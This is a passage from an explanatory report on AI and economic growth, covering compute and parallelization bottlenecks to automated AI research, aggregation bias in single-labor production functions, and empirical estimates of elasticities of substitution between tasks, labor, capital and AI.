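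Computing power is another potential bottleneck, because AI researchers need it to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power is 0.7, the value that one study found for labor and capital in US manufacturing. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a lab had. But manufacturing has little in common with AI research, and no one has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

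Even with enough chips, some work has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could achieve this in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. In the usual growth models, by contrast, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

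Trammell adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows many researchers to work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, are an early example. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, growth explodes as in the standard models.
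- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, growth still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

Trammell still thinks that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and results without years of training, so switching from people to AI could greatly improve coordination once. Each AI researcher may also become smarter, which does not require more researchers to work in parallel. But Trammell shows that an explosion cannot be inferred, as researchers often do, just from AI algorithms having improved faster than the research inputs behind them, because the number of researchers grew too slowly in the past to run into the limit.

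Experiments could measure how close the limit is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. The limit with current tools would be the point at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI development is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as AI improving faster and faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

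(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They then estimate each quantity as follows:

1. The efficiency of AI algorithms roughly tripled each year, and so did the inputs to research, so the return to research is about 1.
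2. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index.
3. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

To estimate the productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 percent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

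The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. If labor accounts for a third of research costs and σ is 1, engineers who work four times as fast raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

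But the threshold is also uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold each estimate implies if research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
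| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The lower estimates cover only the first stage of training, while the two highest cover the whole process of developing a model. With the highest estimate, even 9 percent would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, faster growth in research inputs would reduce the return to research and raise the threshold, and these inputs have recently grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

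The calculation suggests that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough in mid-2026, but it cannot confidently rule out that it was. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that the effect of each extra point is probably growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

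An acceleration could still hit bottlenecks after it starts. If AI can improve only one of two processes that training requires, the other limits the gain, just as meetings did for the office worker. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities help improve AI algorithms, and the feedback loop requires only these. Broad capabilities determine how much AI adds to economic output. Narrow capabilities could improve faster than broad ones because AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. An AI system could become extremely good at making its own training more efficient without getting much better at managing a building site or treating patients.

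If only narrow capabilities accelerated, AI software would advance explosively while GDP growth increased only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they also think the gains could spread. For example, a system trying to improve its test scores might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would also make it better at other work.

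## How a single labor input biases the forecast

Whether fast progress in AI software would spread to building sites and hospitals depends on how an economy's many kinds of work substitute for and depend on one another. Models with a single labor input replace that detail with one total and one elasticity of substitution. Using one total or average to represent many different tasks causes an error called aggregation bias, which can make a forecast of AI's effect too high or too low, depending on which details the model leaves out.

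### Elasticities change as the economy changes

An elasticity of substitution describes how firms respond from one starting point. If remote work becomes 1 percent cheaper and firms use 10 percent more of it, both relative to in-person work, the elasticity is 10 at that point. Firms may not respond as strongly to the next 1 percent drop, let alone to one after the price has fallen by 99 percent. For example, a law firm that wants to travel less will move routine check-ins to video calls first and visits to a crime scene last.

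The CES function assumes σ is constant. This does little harm when quantities change by a few percent, as they do in most of what economists study. But Barnett's calculation in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* multiplies remote labor by up to 1,000, using a σ estimated from data in which remote labor changed far less.

### Two firms behind one elasticity

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, the March 2025 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an example of how far σ can move. It replaces Barnett's single production function with two firms, one that does accounting and one that lays bricks. Both use remote and in-person labor, and customers buy from both. The economy now has one elasticity inside the firms, between remote and in-person labor, and another between the two products. The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average:

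σ for the economy = v × (σ between products) + (1 − v) × (σ inside firms)

The weight v measures how much the firms differ in their mix of labor. It is 1 if accounting uses only remote labor and bricklaying uses only in-person labor, and 0 if both use the same mix or only one firm is left.

In the most striking version, remote labor makes up 75 percent of costs in accounting and 25 percent in bricklaying. Each firm follows an almost fixed recipe (σ = 0.01), but customers treat the two products as near-perfect substitutes (σ = 44). These numbers put v at 0.23, so σ for the economy is 0.23 × 44, or about 10. Then remote labor becomes abundant:

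1. Accounting uses three times as much remote as in-person labor, so it becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying.
2. Customers switch to accounting, and workers follow. The economy uses much more remote labor for each in-person worker, although neither firm has changed its methods.
3. When remote labor has grown about fourfold, the bricklaying firm closes. All in-person workers now work in accounting.
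4. From then on, extra remote labor is useless, because no more in-person workers are available to go with it.

In-person labor made up 58 percent of all costs at the start, and accounting needs it for 25 percent of its costs. Output therefore stops growing at about 0.58 ÷ 0.25, or 2.3 times its original level. The table compares this economy with a CES function that has the same starting point and a σ of 10.

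| Increase in remote labor | Output with a constant σ of 10 | Output with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 39 times | 2.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 380 times | 2.3 times |

Data from a period in which remote labor grew less than fourfold could not tell these two economies apart.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* gives the starting share of remote work as 34 percent, to match Barnett's figure, but these settings imply 42 percent. The argument still holds with a 34 percent share and the same starting σ, because output would then stop growing at about 2.6 times its original level.

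Other versions of the example are milder, with accounting 99 percent remote, bricklaying 1 percent remote, and a σ of 10 between the products. With σ = 0.01 inside firms, output still rises about 50-fold, because accounting can expand greatly with very few in-person workers. With σ = 0.25 inside firms, a thousandfold increase in remote labor raises output roughly 230-fold, compared with 300-fold in Barnett's calculation.

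The example proves that an elasticity of 10 today is compatible with a low ceiling on output, but not that the US economy has such a ceiling. Output stalls at 2.3 times its initial level only if a 1 percent fall in the price of accounting leads customers to buy 44 percent more of it relative to brickwork. Few customers would substitute accounting for brickwork that readily.

For more realistic numbers, the reply cites Baqaee and Farhi's benchmark. In it, consumers' elasticity between the products of different industries is 0.9. Firms' elasticity is 0.5 between purchased inputs and their own labor and capital, and 0.001 among the purchased inputs. If σ between accounting and bricklaying were 0.9 instead of 44, σ for the economy would start at about 0.2, far below 10. Realistic numbers therefore give more reason to doubt Barnett's estimate than his assumption that it stays constant.

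Government spending may have inflated that estimate. Most of the variation in remote work since 2008 comes from the pandemic, when the US government spent heavily to support the economy. Output held up partly because of that spending, so a function fitted to those years makes substitution look easier than it was.

The same setup can produce the opposite error. If the firms are still 99 and 1 percent remote, but σ is 0.5 between products and 10 inside firms, the economy's elasticity starts at about 0.9, so a forecaster would expect bottlenecks. If that elasticity stayed constant, a thousandfold increase in remote labor would raise output about 7-fold. Output in the two-firm model rises about 240-fold, because the bricklaying firm gradually replaces its in-person workers, perhaps with remotely operated machines.

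In both directions, the weight v shrinks toward zero as remote labor becomes abundant, so the elasticity within firms eventually determines the outcome. But when firms differ greatly in their mix of labor, that elasticity barely affects the number an economist would measure today.

### Automation looks like better workers and worse machines

A model with a single elasticity has no separate term for automation, in which a firm replaces its own workers with machines. In Jones and Tonetti's task model, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, while the tasks are complements. A two-input CES function has to describe both relationships with one elasticity.

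Jones and Tonetti prove that their task model can nonetheless take the familiar form, with total capital K and total labor L:

Y = [(A·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (B·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The equation looks like the textbook one, but A and B no longer measure only how good machines and workers are. They also depend on β, the share of tasks that machines do. In the simplest case, where machines are equally productive at all of their tasks and workers at all of theirs:

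A = Z × (machine productivity) × (1/β)^(1/(1−σ))

B = Z × (worker productivity) × (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

As before, Z covers anything that raises output whether people or machines do the work. Suppose firms hand another tenth of all tasks to machines, so that β rises from 50 to 60 percent. At σ = 0.3, B rises by 38 percent because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and A falls by 23 percent because the same machines have to cover more.

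This pattern appears in the US data. The table shows average yearly growth rates that Jones and Tonetti calculate from official statistics.

| Sector | TFP | A (machines) | B (workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | −1.0% | 2.3% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
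| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | −1.7% | 2.5% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | −1.2% | 4.6% |

Taken literally, the estimate means that shops' equipment became 1.7 percent less productive each year over the decades when barcode scanners and computers came into use. It is more sensible to think that machines improved while firms spread them over more and more tasks. A forecaster who extended the trend in A would conclude that machines slow growth and workers drive progress, which is nearly the opposite of what Jones and Tonetti find at the level of tasks.

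The elasticity has the same problem. The σ in this formula applies only while machines and workers keep their current tasks, but the elasticity that economists measure between capital and labor also includes the tasks that firms hand over when wages rise. For small changes, the difference is:

capital–labor elasticity = σ between tasks + h ÷ (capital's share of income × labor's share)

Here h is the share of GDP, in percent, that firms shift to machines when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. With income shares of 35 and 65 percent, the divisor is about 0.23. If machines and workers cost about the same in only a few tasks, h might be 0.05. With σ = 0.3 between tasks, the measured elasticity is then about 0.5. If AI made costs similar in many more tasks and raised h to 0.5, the elasticity would be about 2.5.

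A fixed workforce caps output however many machines the economy builds if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is 0.5, but not if it is above 1. An estimate of the elasticity made when machines can take over few additional tasks therefore leads economists to underestimate how much output would grow if AI could take over most tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations avoid this error by letting firms hand over more tasks as machines get cheaper. Even so, growth accelerates slowly in their main scenario, because people improve slowly and the tasks they still do limit output. The size of the bias therefore depends on how many tasks AI brings close to the break-even point and how quickly. Past estimates of the capital–labor elasticity provide little information about either.

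### Averages of unequal gains

Even a forecaster with the right σ can misestimate the effect on output by averaging the gains across tasks. When the office worker's drafting becomes ten times faster, output rises 2.3-fold at σ = 0.5. Averaging the speed-ups gives 5.5, and averaging the cost savings gives 1.8.

A different mistake is to average AI's productivity across tasks before allowing firms to choose where they use it. Suppose an AI system costs as much per hour as a worker, is twice as productive on half of an office's tasks and cannot do the rest. On average it is as productive as the worker, so treating it as one more employee suggests no gain. But the office would use AI only for the tasks it does better. At σ = 0.5, this would raise output by 37 percent on the same budget.

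An economy-wide study of Australia shows how much this can matter. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, simulate 45 industries and 97 occupations, with prices and wages that adjust until every market clears. Firms can do each task in three ways:

- A worker does it without AI.
- A worker does it with AI's help.
- Equipment and AI do it without a worker.

They choose whichever is cheapest. Since no one knows AI's productivity on each task, Lennox and Dixon draw it at random from a Fréchet distribution, in which most gains are moderate and a few are very large. A low value of the shape parameter, α, makes very large gains more common, giving the distribution a "fat tail".

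In the main scenario, with α = 5, GDP is 29.8 percent higher after roughly two decades. Under alternative assumptions, the gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent. Lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the gain, while raising the elasticities of substitution from 0.25 to 0.75 changes it by only 2.6 percentage points.

Part of α's effect comes from how Lennox and Dixon fit the model to data. They use scores from the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia for the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could help with, which averages 64 percent. They set the distribution so that AI beats an unaided worker on that share of tasks, whatever α is. The table shows the result for an occupation with the average score, before counting the cost of AI services.

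| α | Tasks on which AI helps | Tasks at least twice as fast | Average speed-up where AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (thin tail) | 64% | 0.8% | 21% |
| 5 | 64% | 3% | 32% |
| 3 (fat tail) | 64% | 12% | 66% |

A fatter tail therefore raises the average gain as well as the spread, so the much larger GDP gain is only partly an effect of inequality between tasks. All three rows have the same exposure but different gains, so an exposure score alone is a poor guide to the size of the gain. Lennox and Dixon acknowledge that they have little evidence for choosing between the values of α.

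Their finding that elasticities matter much less depends on the speed-ups being modest. With an average speed-up of about a third, the simulation stays close to the range where Hulten's theorem works and σ drops out of the calculation. If AI made many tasks ten times faster, σ would matter far more, as the second-order term in Baqaee and Farhi's formula implies.

Averaging can also hide overlap. By the same scores, AI could automate 38 percent of tasks on average, and it could also assist workers on many of them. A firm can do each task in only one way, so adding the two scores would count some tasks twice. When Lennox and Dixon assume a stronger overlap, the GDP gain shrinks substantially, and more tasks go to workers with AI and fewer to machines.

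Changes on this scale can leave total labor, L, unchanged. The simulation holds the workforce constant, and employment in individual occupations changes by between −22 and +13 percent. But work equivalent to about two thirds of what Australians do today is no longer done by unaided workers.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, makes a similar point about single jobs. Two occupations with the same average exposure can have very different gains in output per worker, depending on whether AI affects a few tasks or all of them. Suppose AI saves half of the working time in two jobs, by doing half of the tasks entirely in the first and by halving the time for every task in the second. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can spend the saved time on any task, output per worker rises fourfold in the first job and twofold in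 the second. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, it doubles in both.

Barnett's forecast also counts every task as equally valuable, although remote tasks tend to be in better-paid jobs. Dingel and Neiman found that fully remote jobs account for 46 percent of wages. Using that share instead of 34 percent would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 1.5 to almost 1.9 times current output, if nobody changes jobs. Correcting for hidden bottlenecks would instead lower the forecast.

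### When a single total is legitimate

Economists worked out much of this problem long before AI. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker imagined an economy of many small workshops, each with its own fixed recipe of labor and machines. When wages rise, the workshops that need the most labor close, so the economy uses fewer workers per machine even though no workshop has changed its recipe. Houthakker showed that if the recipes follow a Pareto distribution, the lopsided pattern that also describes top incomes, total output follows a Cobb-Douglas function exactly. An economist who had only national statistics would report an elasticity of substitution of 1, although it is 0 inside every workshop.

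Here the measured elasticity reflects the variety of recipes already in use. AI adds new recipes, and the old variety contains no information about them. Lennox and Dixon's approach is similar to Houthakker's. Their random draws also add up to a function that resembles a CES function, but its weights change with prices as firms move tasks between workers and AI.

In the 1960s, Franklin Fisher of MIT worked out the conditions under which economists can combine different inputs into one. For a single total of labor to exist, all firms that face the same wages must employ the various kinds of labor in the same proportions. Accounting firms and construction firms employ different mixes of workers, so they don't meet this condition. Fisher concluded that such strict conditions almost never hold in a real economy.

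Aggregate production functions have nevertheless described past growth fairly well. In 1971, Fisher examined why by simulating economies that broke the conditions for aggregation. A Cobb-Douglas function still predicted wages well whenever labor's share of income was steady. That share changed little in the 20th century, so a good fit to that period is weak evidence that such a function would work if AI changed the share a lot. In the Australian simulation, labor's share falls from 60 to 52 percent.

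A total that weights hours by wages often works well enough under the weaker condition that the relative wages of different kinds of work change little. Population growth roughly met this condition, and AI that could do nearly everything would too. AI that makes accounting almost free but does not affect bricklaying would severely violate it.

Using a single labor total also assumes that any employer can use a displaced accountant's hours, which makes the gains look too quick. This error is separate from choosing the wrong elasticity of substitution (σ).

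For AI that takes over only remote work, the largest errors are probably those that make a forecast too high. Barnett's high case depends on σ staying near 10 while remote labor grows a thousandfold, and no evidence covers a change of that size. For forecasts several decades ahead, the more serious risk is that they are too low, because a model that fixes the list of human tasks doesn't allow the tasks that become bottlenecks to be automated.

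| Simplification | Effect on the forecast | When the error is small |
|---|---|---|
| One constant elasticity between remote and in-person work | Too high if firms cannot easily change their own methods, too low if they can | Remote labor grows no more than it did in the data |
| A capital–labor elasticity from past data | Too low | AI takes over tasks no faster than earlier machines did |
| AI workers as extra labor of every kind | Too high | AI can do nearly all tasks |
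| Displaced workers as available for any job | Too high, mostly in the early years | The forecast looks decades ahead |
| The average speed-up across tasks | Too high if σ between tasks is below 2 | Speed-ups are small or similar |
| The average cost saving across tasks | Too low if σ between tasks is above 0 | Savings are small or similar |
| AI's average performance across tasks | Too low | AI is about equally good at all tasks |
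| Equal value for every task | Too low if AI takes over well-paid work | Wages are similar across tasks |

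## What is known about substitution between tasks

Almost no study measures how well the tasks AI does can substitute for the tasks people do. Forecasters therefore borrow values of σ estimated for other pairs of inputs, such as machines and workers, or choose their own. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 between tasks, and Barnett uses 0.5 and 10 between remote and in-person work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of AI in an aging economy, assumes an elasticity of 2 between AI and labor. At that value, more AI raises wages but lowers labor's share of income. Above about 3, more AI would also lower wages.

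To estimate an elasticity, economists compare a change in relative prices with the change in relative quantities that followed. Official statistics cover wages, hours and spending on machines, but not how many contracts lawyers reviewed or what each review cost, so nobody can do this calculation for the tasks of a whole economy.

### Capital and labor

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The estimates average 0.9. The researchers traced this high average to three problems. Economists tend to publish results selectively. Some studies compare countries, which differ in much more than wages. Others leave out the equation for how much capital firms choose to use at a given price. Without these problems, the average would be 0.3.

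The 0.3 depends on a judgment about which methods are best, but Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, also found a value below 1 with a very different method. They estimated from the US Census of Manufactures for 1987 to 2007 how individual factories adjust their mix of machines and workers when wages rise. Higher wages also shift production toward factories that need fewer workers, and this shift matters more if factories differ a lot in how many workers they need. Adding the two effects gives 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 study by Young, which fitted a CES function with capital, labor and purchased inputs to US industry data and found 0.4 to 0.5.

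These studies cover ordinary capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI in developing economies, makes this point about the manufacturing estimate, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that total capital combines too many types of equipment to be informative about AI. Some economists have instead linked specific machines to the jobs that use them, such as diagnostic equipment in healthcare. This approach is closer to what forecasters need, but according to the review, it treats substitution as a fixed property of the technology, when substitution also depends on how firms organize work.

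Jones and Tonetti treat all of these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks, because the measured elasticity also reflects firms handing tasks over to machines when wages rise. The limit can fail if machines and workers replace each other less easily within a task than one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming perfect substitution within each task. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) consider this a very strong assumption. A delivery, for example, needs both a truck and a driver.

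Without data on individual tasks, economists can estimate only a mixture of the elasticity within tasks and the elasticity between them. The weighted average from the example of the accounting and bricklaying firms applies here too, with tasks in place of firms:

measured elasticity = v × (σ between tasks) + (1 − v) × (σ within tasks)

Suppose machines account for 75 percent of costs in half of all tasks and 25 percent in the other half, which makes v equal to 0.25. If σ is 2 between tasks and 0.1 within them, the measured elasticity is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.6. A forecaster who took 0.6 as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks would conclude that tasks are complements, even though they are good substitutes. Perfect substitution within a task describes AI that reviews a contract from start to finish better than it describes trucks, but the estimates come from data on machines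 like trucks.

### The income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti also infer a low σ from the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although firms now use far more computing power. When something gets cheaper and its share of spending shrinks, σ is below 1. They think this pattern may be very informative about AI.

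However, the size of the fall does not support an elasticity of 0.3. The table shows what the CES function would predict for a share that started at 4.3 percent if computing had become 90 percent cheaper relative to everything else since 2000 and computers had kept doing the same tasks.

| σ between computing and everything else | Income share of computers after the price drop |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% |
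| 0.84 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 31% |

The actual decline in computers' income share matches a σ of about 0.84, and a larger price drop would imply a σ closer to 1. A σ of 0.3 is still possible in Jones and Tonetti's model, because firms also gave computers new tasks, which raised the share while falling prices reduced it. The share's rise in the late 1990s fits that explanation, since computers were getting cheaper then too. But the income share alone cannot distinguish a low σ with rapid automation from a higher σ with little automation. It is much better evidence against a σ of 2 or more.

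The evidence also changes if software is counted alongside computers, as it should be for AI. Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise occurred in the industries that produce software, and the share of digital capital rose only modestly elsewhere. The increase might therefore reflect heavy investment by a few AI developers rather than substitution across the economy.

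Cloud computing distorts capital income figures for individual industries. If a retailer buys a server, national statistics count the income it generates as capital income in retail, but if the retailer rents the same computing power from a cloud company, they count the payment as an ordinary purchase. The statistics therefore understate the importance of capital in industries that use AI, which makes estimates of σ for those industries too low. For the economy as a whole, the error mostly disappears because the same income shows up at the cloud company, so cloud computing is not a good explanation for the falling share of computers in total income.

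### Skilled workers, purchased inputs and food

Barnett's case for a σ well above 1 relies partly on the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. Economists usually estimate this elasticity by checking how much the wage advantage of graduates shrinks when their numbers grow. If the number of graduates per non-graduate rises by 10 percent and graduates' relative wage falls by 7 percent, the elasticity is 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.4.

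Dividing by the slope makes σ very sensitive to small changes in the slope when the slope is near zero. A slope of 0.25 gives a σ of 4, and a slope of 0.01 gives 100. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, found published estimates of σ from −437 to 1,000.

The same team has reached opposite conclusions from this literature. In the 2021 working paper, they collected 729 estimates of σ from 76 studies, with an average of 1.9 after limiting the influence of extreme values. They reasoned that this average must be too high because researchers rarely publish elasticities near or below zero, which look wrong. They also found that errors in the data flatten the estimated slopes, which inflates σ further. Their corrected value for the United States was 0.6 to 0.9, which would make skilled and unskilled workers complements.

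The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), corrects the slopes instead of the elasticities. Slopes close to zero imply a very high σ, but researchers tend not to publish them because they look like a failure to find any effect. The published slopes are therefore too steep on average. Correcting for this gives a σ of 4, with a lower bound of 2. Barnett cites this value, which comes from a set of 682 estimates.

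The later approach is more convincing because most of these studies estimate the slope. Even so, a correction that can turn 1.9 into either 0.7 or 4 is a weak basis for a forecast. Graduates can also do most of the work that non-graduates do, so the elasticity partly reflects people moving between tasks. An AI system limited to remote work cannot do warehouse work, so 4 is probably too high for substitution between remote and in-person tasks.

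Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between the goods and services that industries buy from one another are close to zero. A 2017 study by Atalay found this for purchases between US industries, and Baqaee and Farhi's benchmark uses 0.001. A bakery that runs short of flour, for example, cannot make up for it with electricity. But these figures describe substitution within current products and production methods. Over decades, firms redesign their products, as carmakers did when they replaced steel parts with plastic and aluminum, so an elasticity near zero is a poor guide to the long run.

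Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5, for food and other goods, has the weakest basis. It goes back to a 2015 paper by Anand and colleagues on inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed values between 0.34 and 0.6 without estimating them.

The next table shows how much the choice of value matters in Jones and Tonetti's example, where AI does all cognitive work for free, that work is worth a third of GDP, and nobody changes jobs.

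| Inputs | Estimate of σ | Output in the free cognitive work example |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services that industries buy from one another | about 0 | 1.0 times |
| Capital and labor, 121 studies after corrections | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Capital and labor, US industries | 0.4–0.5 | 1.3–1.5 times |
| Capital and labor, US manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 1.5–2.6 times |
| Skilled and unskilled labor, 2021 working paper | 0.6–0.9 | 1.8–38 times |
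| Skilled and unskilled labor, 2024 published version | 4 | no limit |

The capital–labor estimates are the most useful of these because they come from several independent methods and stay below 1 after corrections. They make it sensible to assume that σ is below 1 for the next several years, but they give little reason to choose 0.3 over 0.6.

### The pandemic as an experiment

Barnett's 12.9 is the only estimate of σ that directly compares remote with in-person work. It depends mostly on the move to working from home in 2020, which cannot be used to estimate σ.

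Suppose every house needs an architect's plan and a bricklayer's labor in fixed proportion, so the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is zero. If the architects start working from home and everyone does the same work as before, output does not change, but measured remote labor rises and in-person labor falls. A CES function fitted to these data would treat remote and in-person labor as almost perfect substitutes, even though neither task can replace the other.

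The work that moved online during the pandemic was the easiest to move, so the pandemic mainly showed how little location matters for desk work. To learn about σ, economists would need cases where in-person work became scarce while remote work expanded. Closed restaurants and theaters come closer to this, but most of the in-person work that remote workers depended on, such as running power plants and delivering food, continued.

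Government support for the economy also pushed up the 12.9 figure. Barnett mentions that official statistics may have missed a loss of quality, for example when doctors replaced visits with video calls. A better test would compare industries by how much of their in-person work stopped, and would separate out the effect of government support.

### Estimates that use AI itself

Since 2025, a few studies have estimated substitution from AI data, with very mixed results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power from 27 yearly observations across four AI companies. They found a σ of 2.6 when they measured computing power as a simple total, and −0.1, effectively zero, when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its most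 advanced models.

The first result suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but the second suggests that they could not. Newer models need far more computing power, so a company can own many more chips without being able to run more full-scale experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not think either measure is obviously right, and they warn that the data are unreliable.

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate elasticities of substitution for the whole US economy. They treat AI chips as a separate type of capital and choose the elasticities that best match wages, labor's share of income and the returns on each type of capital. They calculate that the price of a given level of chip performance fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. The stock of AI capital grew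 from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024.

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate a σ of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of high-skilled workers and equipment, and describe the two as complements. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by only about 1 percent, mostly because AI still has a weight of only 2.4 percent in production. For large changes, the difference between 0.89 and the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use matters much more. If σ between tasks were 0.89, free cognitive work would raise output 27-fold instead of 1.2-fold. However, the 0.89 estimate does not measure substitution between tasks, and because it is national, it may mostly reflect the behavior of the few firms that make most of the investment in AI models.

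Data on individual firms give a closer view of tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés to identify which AI applications firms introduced between 2010 and 2023, and compared them with the tasks of each occupation. Firms may adopt AI because they are already growing, so the study predicted adoption from the hiring of AI specialists at other companies from which a firm usually recruits. It has two main results:

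- When AI affected an occupation's tasks more on average, by one standard deviation, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14 percent.
- When the effect was more uneven across the occupation's tasks, by one standard deviation with the average unchanged, that share rose by about 8 percent.

The first result suggests that AI substitutes strongly for people within a task. The second suggests that workers move to tasks AI does not affect and become more productive there, which fits Jones and Tonetti's view that AI and people are substitutes within tasks, while the tasks themselves are complements. But the results combine several elasticities, including the one between occupations, so they do not give a value for σ. The data also end in 2023, so they cover mostly older forms of machine learning.

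Employment figures are even weaker evidence about σ, because a firm that AI makes cheaper to run can win customers from competitors and hire more people, even if AI has replaced many of its tasks. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payment records from the expense management company Ramp to workforce data for 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI per employee had about 10 percent more staff over the following two years than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms that spent little showed no clear change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), based on a US firm survey, found that 66 percent of firms using AI used it to help with tasks and only 2 percent reported job cuts, although deeper deployment was associated with falling employment.

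Spending on freelancers comes closest to a direct measure of substitution. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp data from 2021 to 2025 to follow firms that had hired through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. By the second quarter of 2025, more than half spent nothing on these marketplaces. Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. Among the heaviest users, each $1 cut from marketplace spending went with only $0.03 more spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $0.30 in the next-heaviest group.

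These figures measure cost savings, but they also allow a rough estimate of σ. If AI does the freelancers' work at a hundredth of the price, three cents spent on AI buys three times as much work as a dollar spent on freelancers, which implies a σ of about 0.24 between this work and everything else. Thirty cents buys 30 times as much, which implies a σ of about 0.74. Both values are below 1 because firms spend less in total on work that has become cheaper.

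Stevens could not count payments to Google, Microsoft or Meta in this calculation, or the wages of employees who set up the AI tools, so the true replacement cost is higher and σ would be too. The result for the second group is statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data. The heaviest users had spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later drop might have happened without AI.

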